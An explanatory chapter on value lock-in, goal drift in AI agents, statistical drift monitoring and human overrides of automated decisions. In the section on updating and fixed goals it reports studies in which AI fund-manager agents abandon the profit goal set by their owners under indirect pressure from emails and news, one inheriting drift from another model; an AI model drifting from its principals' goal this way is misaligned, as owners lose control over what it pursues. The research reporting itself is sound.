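A system that defers to people stays in line with what they want now, but it may also have influenced what they want. The loop described in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, in which people and a model count the same evidence twice, was about factual beliefs. Moral values can also become entrenched across a whole society, which is called value lock-in. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that AI could cause this by learning the values of its time and reinforcing them in millions of conversations. For example, an AI system trained on the views of a society that accepted slavery could have made abolition harder.

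The researchers built a set of tests from historical texts dating from 1221 to 2022. They trained language models on the texts of each century from the 13th to the 21st, to stand in for the people of that time, and compared models' values on 19 measures. An AI system then has three tasks:

- **Following:** the system receives each century's preferences in turn and has to match them.
- **Predicting:** it receives the same information, but the score gives more weight to the values of later centuries.
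- **Co-evolving:** the system learns from the stand-in for people, which is in turn trained on the system's answers. The score depends on how close the stand-in's values come to those of later centuries.

Qiu and colleagues included prediction because they think that only following current values tends to reinforce those values. They compared simple updating, which retrains the system on each century's preferences, with methods that project past trends forward and train on the result. Neither approach was clearly better. With one common training method, simple updating scored slightly higher at following (7.03, against 6.95 for the best projection method) and at predicting (31.7 against 31.3). Projection scored higher at co-evolving (39.0 against 36.7), but simple updating with a different training method reached 38.6. The researchers call the results exploratory.

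The stand-ins also represent historical people poorly. Almost all the texts are in English, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. More seriously, the prediction and co-evolution scores treat closeness to later values as progress. Qiu and colleagues present this as neutral because it does not specify a direction in advance. But if values had become worse and stayed worse, a system that contributed to the decline would still have scored well, because the tests measure whether a system keeps up with moral change, not whether the change is an improvement.

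### Updating goals and fixed goals

The case for fixed goals is that anyone who can change a system's goal can also misuse the system. Arike and colleagues put pressure on AI models acting as fund managers, using news of successful competitors and emails from dissatisfied stakeholders, none of which directly told the models to change their goal. When the prompt simply stated that the goal was profit, the share of available money that went into the right stocks fell by 51 to 93 percentage points compared with runs without pressure, depending on the model. The models drifted without any real decision by the fund's owners to change the goal, and telling them that profit was their only goal reduced the drift significantly.

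Newer models resist this kind of pressure better. In Menon and colleagues' tests, all except GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift over 30 quarters. But several of them drifted when they took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered off course.

Fixed goals are a problem when the original goal needs correcting. In another of Menon and colleagues' simulations, an agent manages the queue in an emergency department and is told to put insured patients first. Messages from the administration and the deaths of critically ill patients put pressure on it to treat the sickest first. Menon and colleagues score any move towards medical need as drift. This is a reasonable measure of obedience, but many hospitals would want such an instruction questioned. They also warn that agents that resist drift may be harder to correct.

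Much of the conflict disappears if a system distinguishes between people who are allowed to change its goal and people who are only allowed to argue about it. GPT-5.1 kept its goal under pressure from emails and news, and when a user's message directly contradicted the system prompt. But the GPT models switched immediately when the researchers edited the system prompt. At least in that simulation, resistance to pressure did not prevent a legitimate change of goal.

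This does not help if the person with authority is mistaken, or if nobody with authority has noticed that the goal is out of date. It also makes control of the system prompt more important, because an agent that obeys every edit will obey an intruder's. If an agent ignores every user, it will also ignore the hospital doctor who first sees that the instructions are causing harm.

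## What automatic monitoring can and cannot detect

Many organisations use software to help detect outdated rules in an automated system while it is in use. Some of these monitors compare new batches of inputs with old ones, some look for single unfamiliar cases, and some track how often the system is wrong.

### Comparing old inputs with new ones

One model judges from photographs whether debris has blocked a culvert. When the share of blocked culverts rose from 5% to 20% in the stormy year, the share of dark inlets rose from 13.5% to 24%. A monitor can count the dark inlets in a batch of pictures from each period and calculate how often chance alone would produce such a large gap. With 200 pictures per batch, it would count about 27 in the first and 48 in the second. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, so the monitor would raise an alarm.

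A monitor that compared only the model's answers would miss this change. If the model relies only on how dark the inlet is, it labels every culvert "clear" in both years.

Other kinds of data need other measures. For numbers, engineers often use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the shares of old and new cases that fall below any one value. If 60% of storms used to bring less than 20 millimetres of rain and only 45% do now, the statistic is at least 0.15. The software that Fernández-Narro and colleagues built uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. It can compare free text or images only after another model has converted them into lists of numbers.

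In large batches, these tests pick up differences too small to matter. With 20,000 pictures in each batch, a rise in dark inlets from 13.5% to 14.2% would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level but would hardly affect anyone's decisions.

### Flagging single unfamiliar cases

One strange case barely changes the statistics of a batch, so out-of-distribution detection checks each case as it arrives. A common version measures how far the new case is from its nearest neighbours in a set of reference cases, and flags it if the distance exceeds a limit. The system can then leave the case undecided or pass it to a person. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a system for monitoring language models that choose between options, applies this test to the text describing each situation. The glider tool similarly excluded wings too unlike those in its training data.

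Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to illustrate the cases a distance test has to handle. A car developed for Europe may encounter a Chinese sign, which is outside the conditions its developers designed for, or a rare European sign that appeared in only a few training pictures. It may also misread a sign that was in the training pictures but that the model failed to learn. The test should flag the Chinese sign and may flag the rare one. It will probably pass the third sign, because the reference pool contains pictures like it. It would also pass a familiar sign whose legal meaning had changed, which is the case that matters most for outdated rules.

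### Tracking the error rate

Error tracking compares the system's answers with the right ones. The best-known version is the Drift Detection Method, which Gama and colleagues published in 2004. Its input is a stream of decisions, each marked right or wrong. After i cases with an error rate of p, the method calculates a standard deviation, the typical size of the random error in p:

s = √(p(1 − p)/i)

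The method stores the error rate p and its standard deviation s from the moment when p + s was lowest. If that was after 900 cases with an error rate of 10%, then s = √(0.1 × 0.9/900) = 0.01, or 1 percentage point. The method issues a warning when the current p + s reaches the stored p + 2s, which is 12%, and signals drift when it reaches the stored p + 3s, which is 13%.

If the model starts getting 20% of new cases wrong, p rises slowly because it still includes the first 900 cases. The warning comes after about 100 new cases, when p is 11% and s is still about 1 percentage point. The drift alarm comes after about 230 new cases in total, when p reaches 12%. These figures assume that errors arrive at exactly the average rate. A smaller rise, from 10% to 12%, would trigger a warning after about 2,300 new cases but would typically never trigger the drift alarm.

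A detector that averages errors over all past cases is slow to detect a large rise after a long record of good performance. After 90,000 cases with a 10% error rate, the alarm threshold has fallen to 10.3%, but if the error rate then jumps to 20%, it takes about 1,800 more cases to raise the average enough to trigger the alarm. Other detectors avoid this delay by comparing a recent window of cases with an earlier one.

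The method also needs a steady supply of right answers (Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues, *TRACE*, 2026), and many systems do not have one.

### Late alarms, false alarms and unexplained alarms

Raising the alarm at the 12% line would cut the delay from about 230 cases to 100, but random runs of errors would also set off more false alarms. Every monitor involves this trade-off. A daily test with a 5% chance of a false alarm produces one every 20 days on average. Lowering that chance to 1% reduces this to one every 100 days, but stronger evidence is then needed to detect a real change.

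False alarms become more likely when a monitor tests many inputs separately. If each of 50 independent inputs has a 1% daily chance of a false alarm, the daily chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. *SHIFT-JEV* limits false alarms by using simulation to set each alarm level so that no more than 5% of unchanged streams trigger it.

An experiment in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) shows how late an alarm can come. The researchers monitored a small language model that answered questions, using a few human labels supplemented by another model's judgements. From step 200, they added questions that were too hard for it. Its true risk passed the permitted level at step 280, but the alarm came roughly 220 steps later, at about step 500. A comparison method took until about step 530. The delay was the tradeoff for keeping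 the false-alarm rate below its 15% target throughout.

When monitoring raises an alarm, engineers still have to find the cause. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies, describes a shopping website with a model that predicts which customers will leave. A sudden drop in page visits by younger users sets off the same alarm whatever the cause. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, in which case the engineers can wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger customers behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or a fault may have corrupted the data, in which case retraining would fit the model to the fault.

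*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) warns that poorly explained alerts contribute to alert fatigue, in which staff stop taking alarms seriously. One remedy it describes is a map of causes linking the outside world, the model and the surrounding software. A program can use the map to trace an alarm back to its likely source, but only if the map includes that source. Zuniga and colleagues instead trained models to identify the source from examples. They introduced 1,918 faults and changes into records of simulated household tasks, including new rules such as a ban on opening the fridge. The models could usually identify whether the change was in the surroundings, the observations, the decisions, the rules or the controls. But the records listed the rules in force at every step, and few real organisations log rule changes so clearly.

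### Why tests of inputs cannot detect every change

Software cannot detect some changes from inputs alone, however good it is. Imagine two versions of a valley with the same rain, one where the land is still open and one where developers have paved a third of it. A drainage model that uses only rainfall predicts that a 30-millimetre storm will send 2 cubic metres of water a second down the stream in both. That is right for the open valley, but the true figure for the paved one is 6.

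A monitor that receives only the rainfall data must give the same result in both valleys because the data are the same. If it raises an alarm in B, it also raises one in A, where the model is fine. If the rain varies randomly but follows the same distribution in both valleys, a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm in A has exactly a 5% chance of detecting the problem in B.

Adding the model's predictions or stated confidence does not help, because the software computes both from the rainfall. A second model trained on the same old records does not help either, because any disagreement between the two models will be the same in both valleys. A more capable AI monitor would have the same problem, because the necessary information is missing. A flow gauge in the stream or a map of paved land would reveal the difference between the valleys.

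Many real changes leave some trace in the inputs, as the blocked culverts did. Fraud is an exception, because criminals have a reason to make their payments look like everyone else's.

### When the right answers record the old goal

Error tracking avoids this limit only if the recorded answers are right by today's standards. In the town that now wants to hold storm water back, the records still list the fastest-draining pipe as the correct answer for each site. If the culvert tool picks the recorded pipe at 950 of 1,000 sites, an error monitor will report a steady 5% error rate, even if it receives every record without delay. But if the new goal calls for a different pipe at 400 of those 950 sites, the tool is wrong at at least 40% of the 1,000 sites.

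The error rate of the bank's model for builders is just as uninformative. The model predicts their defaults accurately, but the bank's own high interest rate causes half of them.

Leest and colleagues distinguish tracking a model's performance from checking whether the whole system still achieves what its owners want. For the town, the second check would require measuring stored water or downstream flooding. Somebody has to decide that these now matter before software can track them.

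### Monitoring while the outcomes are unknown

Even when the records reflect the current goal, they may arrive late. Suppose a lender makes 100 loans a month and learns after 12 months whether each borrower has defaulted. If its model's error rate jumps from 10% to 20% after 900 known outcomes, the Drift Detection Method needs about 230 outcomes from loans made after the jump to raise an alarm. The lender will have those outcomes a little over 14 months after the jump, when it has already made more than 1,400 loans with the outdated model.

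In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) tested what a lender or card company can learn before outcomes are known. He used 590,540 online card transactions over 182 days, 3.5% of them fraudulent. He trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days and used it to score transactions in the next five 30-day periods. Three monitors tracked the model's scores, 52 input features and the model's uncertainty, without needing to know which transactions were fraudulent.

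Solozobov then altered copies of the data. In one, he added random noise to three inputs. In another, he added noise and changed some labels. In the last, he left the inputs alone and relabelled more and more frauds as legitimate, which reduced the recorded fraud rate from 3.6% in the first period to 0.2% in the fifth. He scored how well the evidence supported further decisions, from 0 to 1, by combining the monitors' readings with the age and completeness of the known outcomes. He also calculated the score using the true outcomes. The table gives the results for the last period, along with the fraud model's F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of frauds caught with the share of fraud alerts that were correct.

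| Change to the data | Periods in which the monitors detected it | Score from monitors | Score from true outcomes | Fraud model's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.294 | 0.167 | 0.142 |
| Inputs only | 5 of 5 | 0.105 | 0.121 | 0.123 |
| Inputs and answers | 5 of 5 | 0.159 | 0.037 | 0.041 |
| Answers only | 0 of 5 | 0.294 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

The change that did the least damage to the model caused the largest fall in the monitors' score, and the change that did the most damage had no effect on it. (Part of the fall in F1 came simply from having so few frauds left to find.)

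Both the perfect detection and the complete failure are unsurprising. The noise pushed the measure of input change to more than 50 times its alarm level, and when only the answers changed, the monitors received the same inputs as before. Solozobov also counted a change as detected if the score differed from that of an unaltered copy of the data. No real company has such a copy, and without one a falling score is ambiguous. Even on the unaltered data, the score fell from 0.751 to 0.294 over the five periods, mainly because the known outcomes became older and scarcer. The experiment illustrates the limit well, but it used one dataset and artificial changes, so it cannot show how often real changes go undetected.

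Companies can estimate performance before all the outcomes arrive, but each method relies on something staying the same. One method uses the model's own confidence. If the model gives ten answers with 90% confidence, the company assumes that nine are right, even after a concept shift has made half of them wrong. Another projects total fraud from the cases that customers report within days, which fails if customers start reporting faster or more slowly. Solozobov lists complaints and staff overrides as further signals. They can reflect real failures, but they take days or weeks to build up, and a change in policy or staffing can also cause them. Of all these signals, he tested only confidence.

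He suggests confirming the true outcomes of some cases at least every 30 days. He presents this interval as a hypothesis, based on his assumptions about how fast evidence ages. The case for regular checks is stronger than the case for 30 days, because only true outcomes can reveal a change that doesn't affect the inputs.

### Letting alarms decide when to retrain

An alarm is worth more if it saves unnecessary work. The credit study by Rahman and Tabassum, in which one well-timed retraining achieved about three-fifths of the benefit of retraining every year, used a rule to choose the time. Each year, the rule measured how far the inputs had moved from those of recent years, averaging Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistics for numbers and Jensen–Shannon measures for categories. It then chose an action:

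- If the inputs had changed little, it did nothing.
- If they had changed moderately, it recalibrated the model's probabilities, but only if these had become inaccurate.
- If they had changed a lot, it retrained the model, and also recalibrated it if its performance had become poor.

Rahman and Tabassum charged 5 units for each retraining and 1 for each recalibration. In the table, volatility is the average yearly change in AUROC plus the average yearly change in calibration error, so a lower figure means steadier performance.

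| Policy, 2010 to 2018 | Average AUROC | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Act on drift | 0.641 | 0.029 | 12 |

Updating the model only in response to drift cost 73% less than retraining it every year. The rule triggered one retraining and two recalibrations, which together cost 7 units, so the reported total of 12 probably includes 5 for training the first model. The study did not estimate how much the lower AUROC would cost the lender in bad loans, so it doesn't show whether the saving is worthwhile.

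The evidence for steadier performance is weak. With only nine years of data, the plausible ranges for volatility overlap heavily (0.026 to 0.069 for acting on drift and 0.028 to 0.066 for yearly retraining). Rahman and Tabassum also chose the alarm levels by comparing 23 distinct sequences of actions on the same nine years. The best of many options tends to score too high, so the figures for the chosen levels are probably too favourable.

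Another weakness is that the rule checks the inputs first and does nothing if they are stable, even if the model's recorded accuracy has collapsed. No investigation would therefore follow a pure concept shift, even if an error monitor had already found it. A safer rule would start an investigation if either the inputs changed or accuracy fell.

### Could a language model read about the change?

The argument about the two valleys applies to monitors that receive only the system's inputs. The new paving would appear in a planning application for a housing estate, and the new drainage goal in the minutes of a council meeting. Language models can read such documents, so they might detect changes that statistical tests cannot.

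No published study appears to have tested how reliably a language model can use a stream of news, complaints or policy documents to identify automated rules that have gone out of date. The nearest evidence comes from narrower tasks.

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to monitor text and images with the help of a language model. The model lists key phrases for each item, and software finds groups of phrases that have become more or less common. The model turns these groups into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere. The monitor then places a small imaginary bet that the answers for the next item will differ from those in a reference set. If nothing has changed, the monitor should not profit on average. If its winnings pass a limit, it raises an alarm.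 The limit controls how often false alarms occur. With a limit of 1,000, for example, at least about 1,000 items should pass on average before a false alarm.

When the share of reviews that mentioned atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%, the language-model version detected the change sooner than any other monitor that was not set up in advance to look for it. It was slower than a monitor that compared numerical summaries of the text when tested on a real change at the University of California, San Francisco, where an update to the software that drafts doctors' notes had changed the notes' whole structure. Staff still found the language model's questions more useful, because they showed that doctors now made fewer edits to reorganise notes or remove unnecessary material. Zhou and colleagues caution that such a monitor may pick out something that merely accompanies the real cause, so experts still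 have to interpret the result.

This monitor used the system's own data. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) comes closer to monitoring the outside world. It presents a benchmark for checking whether an AI agent's stored instructions still match the software services they describe. The benchmark includes 107 real changes collected from software registries and change logs, which are far more orderly than council minutes or letters of complaint. To test for false alarms, it also includes edits that alter the wording or a value without making the instructions wrong.

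Complaints can contain information that monitors lack. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), developers using GPT-4 in March 2023 found that it followed instructions and wrote code differently, although nobody had announced an update. Their forum posts revealed the change about a week after it began, and no monitoring alert had gone off. A program that read the forum could have passed the reports on quickly, but people had to notice the problem and write about it first.

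False alarms could be a serious problem for a monitor that reads everything. Suppose a town's monitor reads 2,000 documents a month, two of which make a rule out of date. If it catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it will raise about 42 alarms a month, of which fewer than two are genuine. The wording of the monitor's questions would also matter, since models in the STALE tests did much better when asked directly about a change than when asked a question that presupposed the old situation. A monitor would probably do better if it checked each document against a list of the town's rules and the reasons for them, but the town would need to have kept such a list.

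The monitor would also have to distinguish decisions from opinions. If the minutes record a vote to store storm water, the monitor can report that the culvert tool has the wrong goal. Fifty letters about flooded gardens would not justify that report, because they show only that some residents are unhappy.

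## How well people notice that a rule no longer fits

Automatic monitors miss some changes, so many organisations also rely on a person who can override the system, such as a caseworker who sees a risk score or an engineer who approves each culvert. The argument for relying on human judgement has four premises:

1. People have information that the system lacks.
2. They recognise when that information matters.
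3. They act on it.
4. Their corrections do more good than harm.

Small failures at each step add up. Suppose a reviewer has the missing information in 80% of the cases where a rule gives the wrong answer, recognises that it matters in 80% of those cases, and acts on it in 80% of the cases where they recognise this. The reviewer then corrects only 0.8³, or about 51%, of the errors. Decisions could still get worse overall if the reviewer also changes many answers that were right.

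### Meehl's broken leg

The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a justified override in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula puts the chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight at 90%. Then his doctor reports that he has just broken his thigh bone. Any sensible person would ignore the formula, however accurate it usually is, because it leaves out broken legs, which are too rare to have been included.

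The example works because the fracture is certain and its effect on a trip to the cinema is obvious. Most reasons for overriding a formula are weaker, and Meehl warned that people find exceptions too often. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), he and two other psychologists, Robyn Dawes and David Faust, concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from statistical predictions make this mistake, so their wrong changes outnumber their right ones.

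Even a reviewer who spots most real exceptions can make a formula's results worse. Suppose a formula is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and 20 of its 100 errors involve a "broken leg". The reviewer spots and corrects 18 of the 20. In the other 980 cases, the reviewer sees an exception that isn't there 5% of the time and reverses 49 answers, of which about 45 were right and 4 were wrong. The number of right answers falls from 900 to 900 + 18 + 4 − 45 = 877. To improve on the formula, this reviewer would have to see false exceptions in fewer than about 2.2% of those 980 cases.

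The same reviewer becomes very useful if the rule goes out of date. Suppose conditions change and the number of broken legs rises from 20 to 200 in every 1,000 cases. The formula alone is then right in about 735 cases. The reviewer, who still catches 90% of the real exceptions and imagines one in 5% of the other cases, raises that to about 881. Overrides that did harm when the rule was new can therefore become valuable later, but the reviewer can't tell from a single case whether conditions have changed enough.

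### Child-welfare staff and miscalculated scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers test the first three premises on real decisions. Staff at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls to send for investigation. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records. If the estimated risk that a child will be removed from home is in the top range, staff need a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation.

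For a time, the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros for some facts, so staff saw some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions. Their data covered 11,802 cases from before and after the tool's introduction.

Staff sent 66% of the cases flagged for mandatory investigation to be investigated, but only 57% of those the tool had flagged by mistake. They were better at correcting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher for investigation, and about 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been well chosen, because after visiting the families, social workers accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others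 in that range.

The staff did not follow the tool blindly, but they investigated most of the families it had wrongly flagged. They showed little sign of correcting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. Their decisions also don't prove that they recognised wrong scores. They had heard the call and could look up the correct facts in the county's records, so a worker who formed an opinion from those and gave the score only some weight would have made the same pattern of decisions.

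De-Arteaga and colleagues think these workers probably benefited from having learned to make decisions before the tool existed, and ask whether later recruits would do as well. They also suggest that the workers might have found the fault if the tool had shown the facts behind each score. People can evidently correct many individual decisions without realising that the system is faulty.

An outdated rule is probably harder to catch than this glitch. In Allegheny County, the correct facts were on file and contradicted the score. An outdated rule can produce a wrong answer from correct facts, so the file may contain nothing to make anyone suspicious.

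### Overrides by judges and managers

Judges differ widely in how often they follow risk scores. According to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, this is a large part of why the scores have changed jail numbers less than their supporters hoped. Some judges also correct in one direction more than the other. When human errors led to incorrect sentencing recommendations in Maryland, judges tended to discount the mistakenly harsh ones but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. In Kentucky, judges overrode scores of low or moderate risk more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

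Two further studies measured whether overrides improved the results. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in a large American city. They estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, followed 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. New employees stayed longer after the companies adopted the test. But managers who more often chose lower-scoring applicants over higher-scoring ones hired employees who left sooner.

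These results are strong evidence against the fourth premise, at least for rules that still work. They are weaker evidence about outdated goals, because the researchers judged each override by the outcome the tool was designed to predict. A manager who hires for something other than length of service may seem to have poor judgement by that measure. Allegheny County did not expect staff to follow the score in every case, because risk was only one consideration alongside resources and recent investigations. An override can therefore reflect a different aim as well as a different prediction.

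### People and AI on unfamiliar cases

If people are better than software at handling change, they should help most on cases unlike the training data. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested this with three tasks. Participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or identified a person's profession from a short online biography.

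The researchers trained simple models on defendants in their mid-twenties or older and on longer biographies, then used younger defendants and shorter biographies as the unfamiliar cases. They recruited 1,296 online workers for each task, and each person judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. One group worked without AI help, and the table compares its accuracy with that of the AI alone. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on the first two tasks and 20% on the third.

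| Task | People, familiar cases | AI, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | AI, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The AI's lead over people shrank on unfamiliar cases in every task, as the researchers had expected. But in the two crime tasks, people's accuracy fell by about five points on these cases, and the gap narrowed only because the AI's accuracy fell further.

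On familiar cases, people with AI help did significantly worse than the AI alone, whatever form the help took. On unfamiliar defendants, they did about as well as the AI, and no form of help made them significantly better than it. On unfamiliar biographies, they still did clearly worse.

People showed some sign of recognising when to doubt the AI. In the crime tasks, they agreed with its wrong predictions less often when the defendant's age was unfamiliar. With biographies, though, they agreed with the AI more often on the unfamiliar cases. Some participants could change details of a case and see how the prediction changed. In the crime tasks, this made people more likely to call the AI's help useful, but it did not improve their decisions.

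The participants were not judges, and half spent less than ten minutes on the whole exercise. Experts with a full case file might do better. But the experiment does not support the idea that ordinary people make up for a model's weaknesses simply because a case is new.

### What 106 experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, and together they produced 370 comparisons. The paper reports these as Hedges' g, the difference in average performance divided by the typical spread of scores. A g of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

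| Performance of people with AI | Effect (g) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Compared with the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – in tasks that involved creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – where AI alone was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
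| – where people alone were better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

The encouraging result in the first row comes from a weak test. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people advised by a more accurate AI can improve just by always accepting its advice, which leaves no reason for them to be involved. The remaining rows use a stricter standard, comparing people working with AI to whichever of the two was better alone. On average, people with AI did worse.

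The last two rows matter most for outdated rules. In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%. Together they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. In a bird identification task, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

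An outdated rule could make the AI less accurate than its human supervisors, in which case their overrides may begin to help. This is an inference from the meta-analysis, which compares different tasks rather than one task before and after a change. Supervisors would also have to realise that they had become the better judges, perhaps after years in which the AI was right more often.

People are more likely to learn when a rule no longer fits if someone tells them how each decision turned out. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind a meta-analysis and found that only 10 included such feedback. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 decisions with no practice. The average effect of combining people and AI, compared with the better of the two alone, was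 −0.17 without feedback and +0.12 with it, though neither was clearly different from zero.

The contrast was sharper when the AI also explained its answers. Explanations without feedback were associated with a clear loss (−0.31), and explanations with feedback were associated with a gain (+0.30, with a plausible range from −0.18 to 0.48). No experiment had varied the feedback itself, so other differences between the studies may explain some of the contrast. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary it. If feedback does make the difference, human reviewers have much the same weakness as drift detectors, because both depend on true outcomes, which often arrive late or not at all.

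### People also keep using old methods

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published *Mechanization in Problem Solving*, a set of experiments on how a successful method can stop people from seeing a better one. Participants had to measure out an amount of water using three jars. In one problem, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then use it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice:

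127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

Several more practice problems could be solved the same way. Participants then received jars of 23, 49 and 3 units with a target of 20. The practised method still works, because 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but it is much quicker to fill the 23-unit jar and pour off 3. Most people who had done the practice problems used the long method, while those who had skipped them usually found the short one. A later problem had jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25. The practised method gives 42, so only 28 − 3 works. Many people who had done the practice problems failed to solve it.

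The second problem resembles a software function that still runs after a better one has replaced it. Nothing goes wrong, so nobody has a reason to look for an alternative. The third is more worrying because the old method visibly failed and many people still could not stop using it. Luchins warned some participants not to be blind, which reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. These were quick puzzles with nothing at stake, but doctors have also persisted with methods after strong evidence against them emerged.

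In 2001 a Belgian trial reported that fewer intensive-care patients died under tight control, in which staff use insulin to keep blood sugar within the normal range. In 2009 a much larger trial, NICE-SUGAR, found the opposite, with 27.5% of patients under tight control dying within 90 days, compared with 24.9% of the others. Niven and colleagues (2015) examined records from more than 100 American intensive care units and found that the use of tight control had risen slowly after the first trial and did not fall after the second.

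In this example, the evidence changed while patients' bodies stayed the same, so the practice was probably wrong from the start. The example is still a useful test of the premises, because a leading medical journal published the new evidence and it did not change what staff did over the following years. The profession's long use of the race adjustment in kidney tests also shows that having experts in charge does not guarantee that someone will question a rule.

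### Automation bias

Working with an automated system can make people less likely to notice its mistakes. The tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias, and researchers divide people's resulting errors into two kinds. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system gave no warning, as when an engineer overlooks a blocked culvert that the software has labelled clear. In a commission error, a person acts on bad advice despite evidence against it, as when the engineer follows the software's recommendation to replace a sound pipe that an inspector has just approved.

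The effect can be large even among specialists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists were correct about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%.

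De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely too much on automation (automation bias), while having to answer for their decisions made them rely on it less. They also describe the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people stop using a system after seeing it make a mistake, even though it is still more accurate than they are. Most research on automation bias has used tasks such as flying or diagnosis, where the right answer already exists, whereas algorithm aversion has appeared mainly in predictions of future behaviour.

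While a rule works well, people have good reason to check it less. When it begins to fail, they may miss the first mistake, and a conspicuous later one may lead them to abandon parts of the system that still work. Both tendencies make an outdated rule harder to manage.

### Do people lose the skill to check?

People who rely on a system for years may also get worse at doing the task without it, which is called deskilling. The best-known medical evidence comes from a Polish study that Budzyń and colleagues published in 2025. The doctors in the study performed colonoscopies, using a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Their four centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it.

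The study compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. Zhou (2025) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The plausible range for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had been in practice for an average of 28 years.

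The study does not prove that AI caused the decline. Zhou notes that the patients before and after differed in ways that adjustment may not fully correct for. Zhou also notes that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) adds that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 once AI was in use, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may just have changed their habits.

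In their letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe a more benign possibility, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors with a reliable tool may practise spotting growths less and pay more attention to other parts of the examination. That becomes unsafe if the tool fails and nobody has kept up the skill it replaced. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

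A later trial in Norway followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use, and found no deskilling (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
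|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

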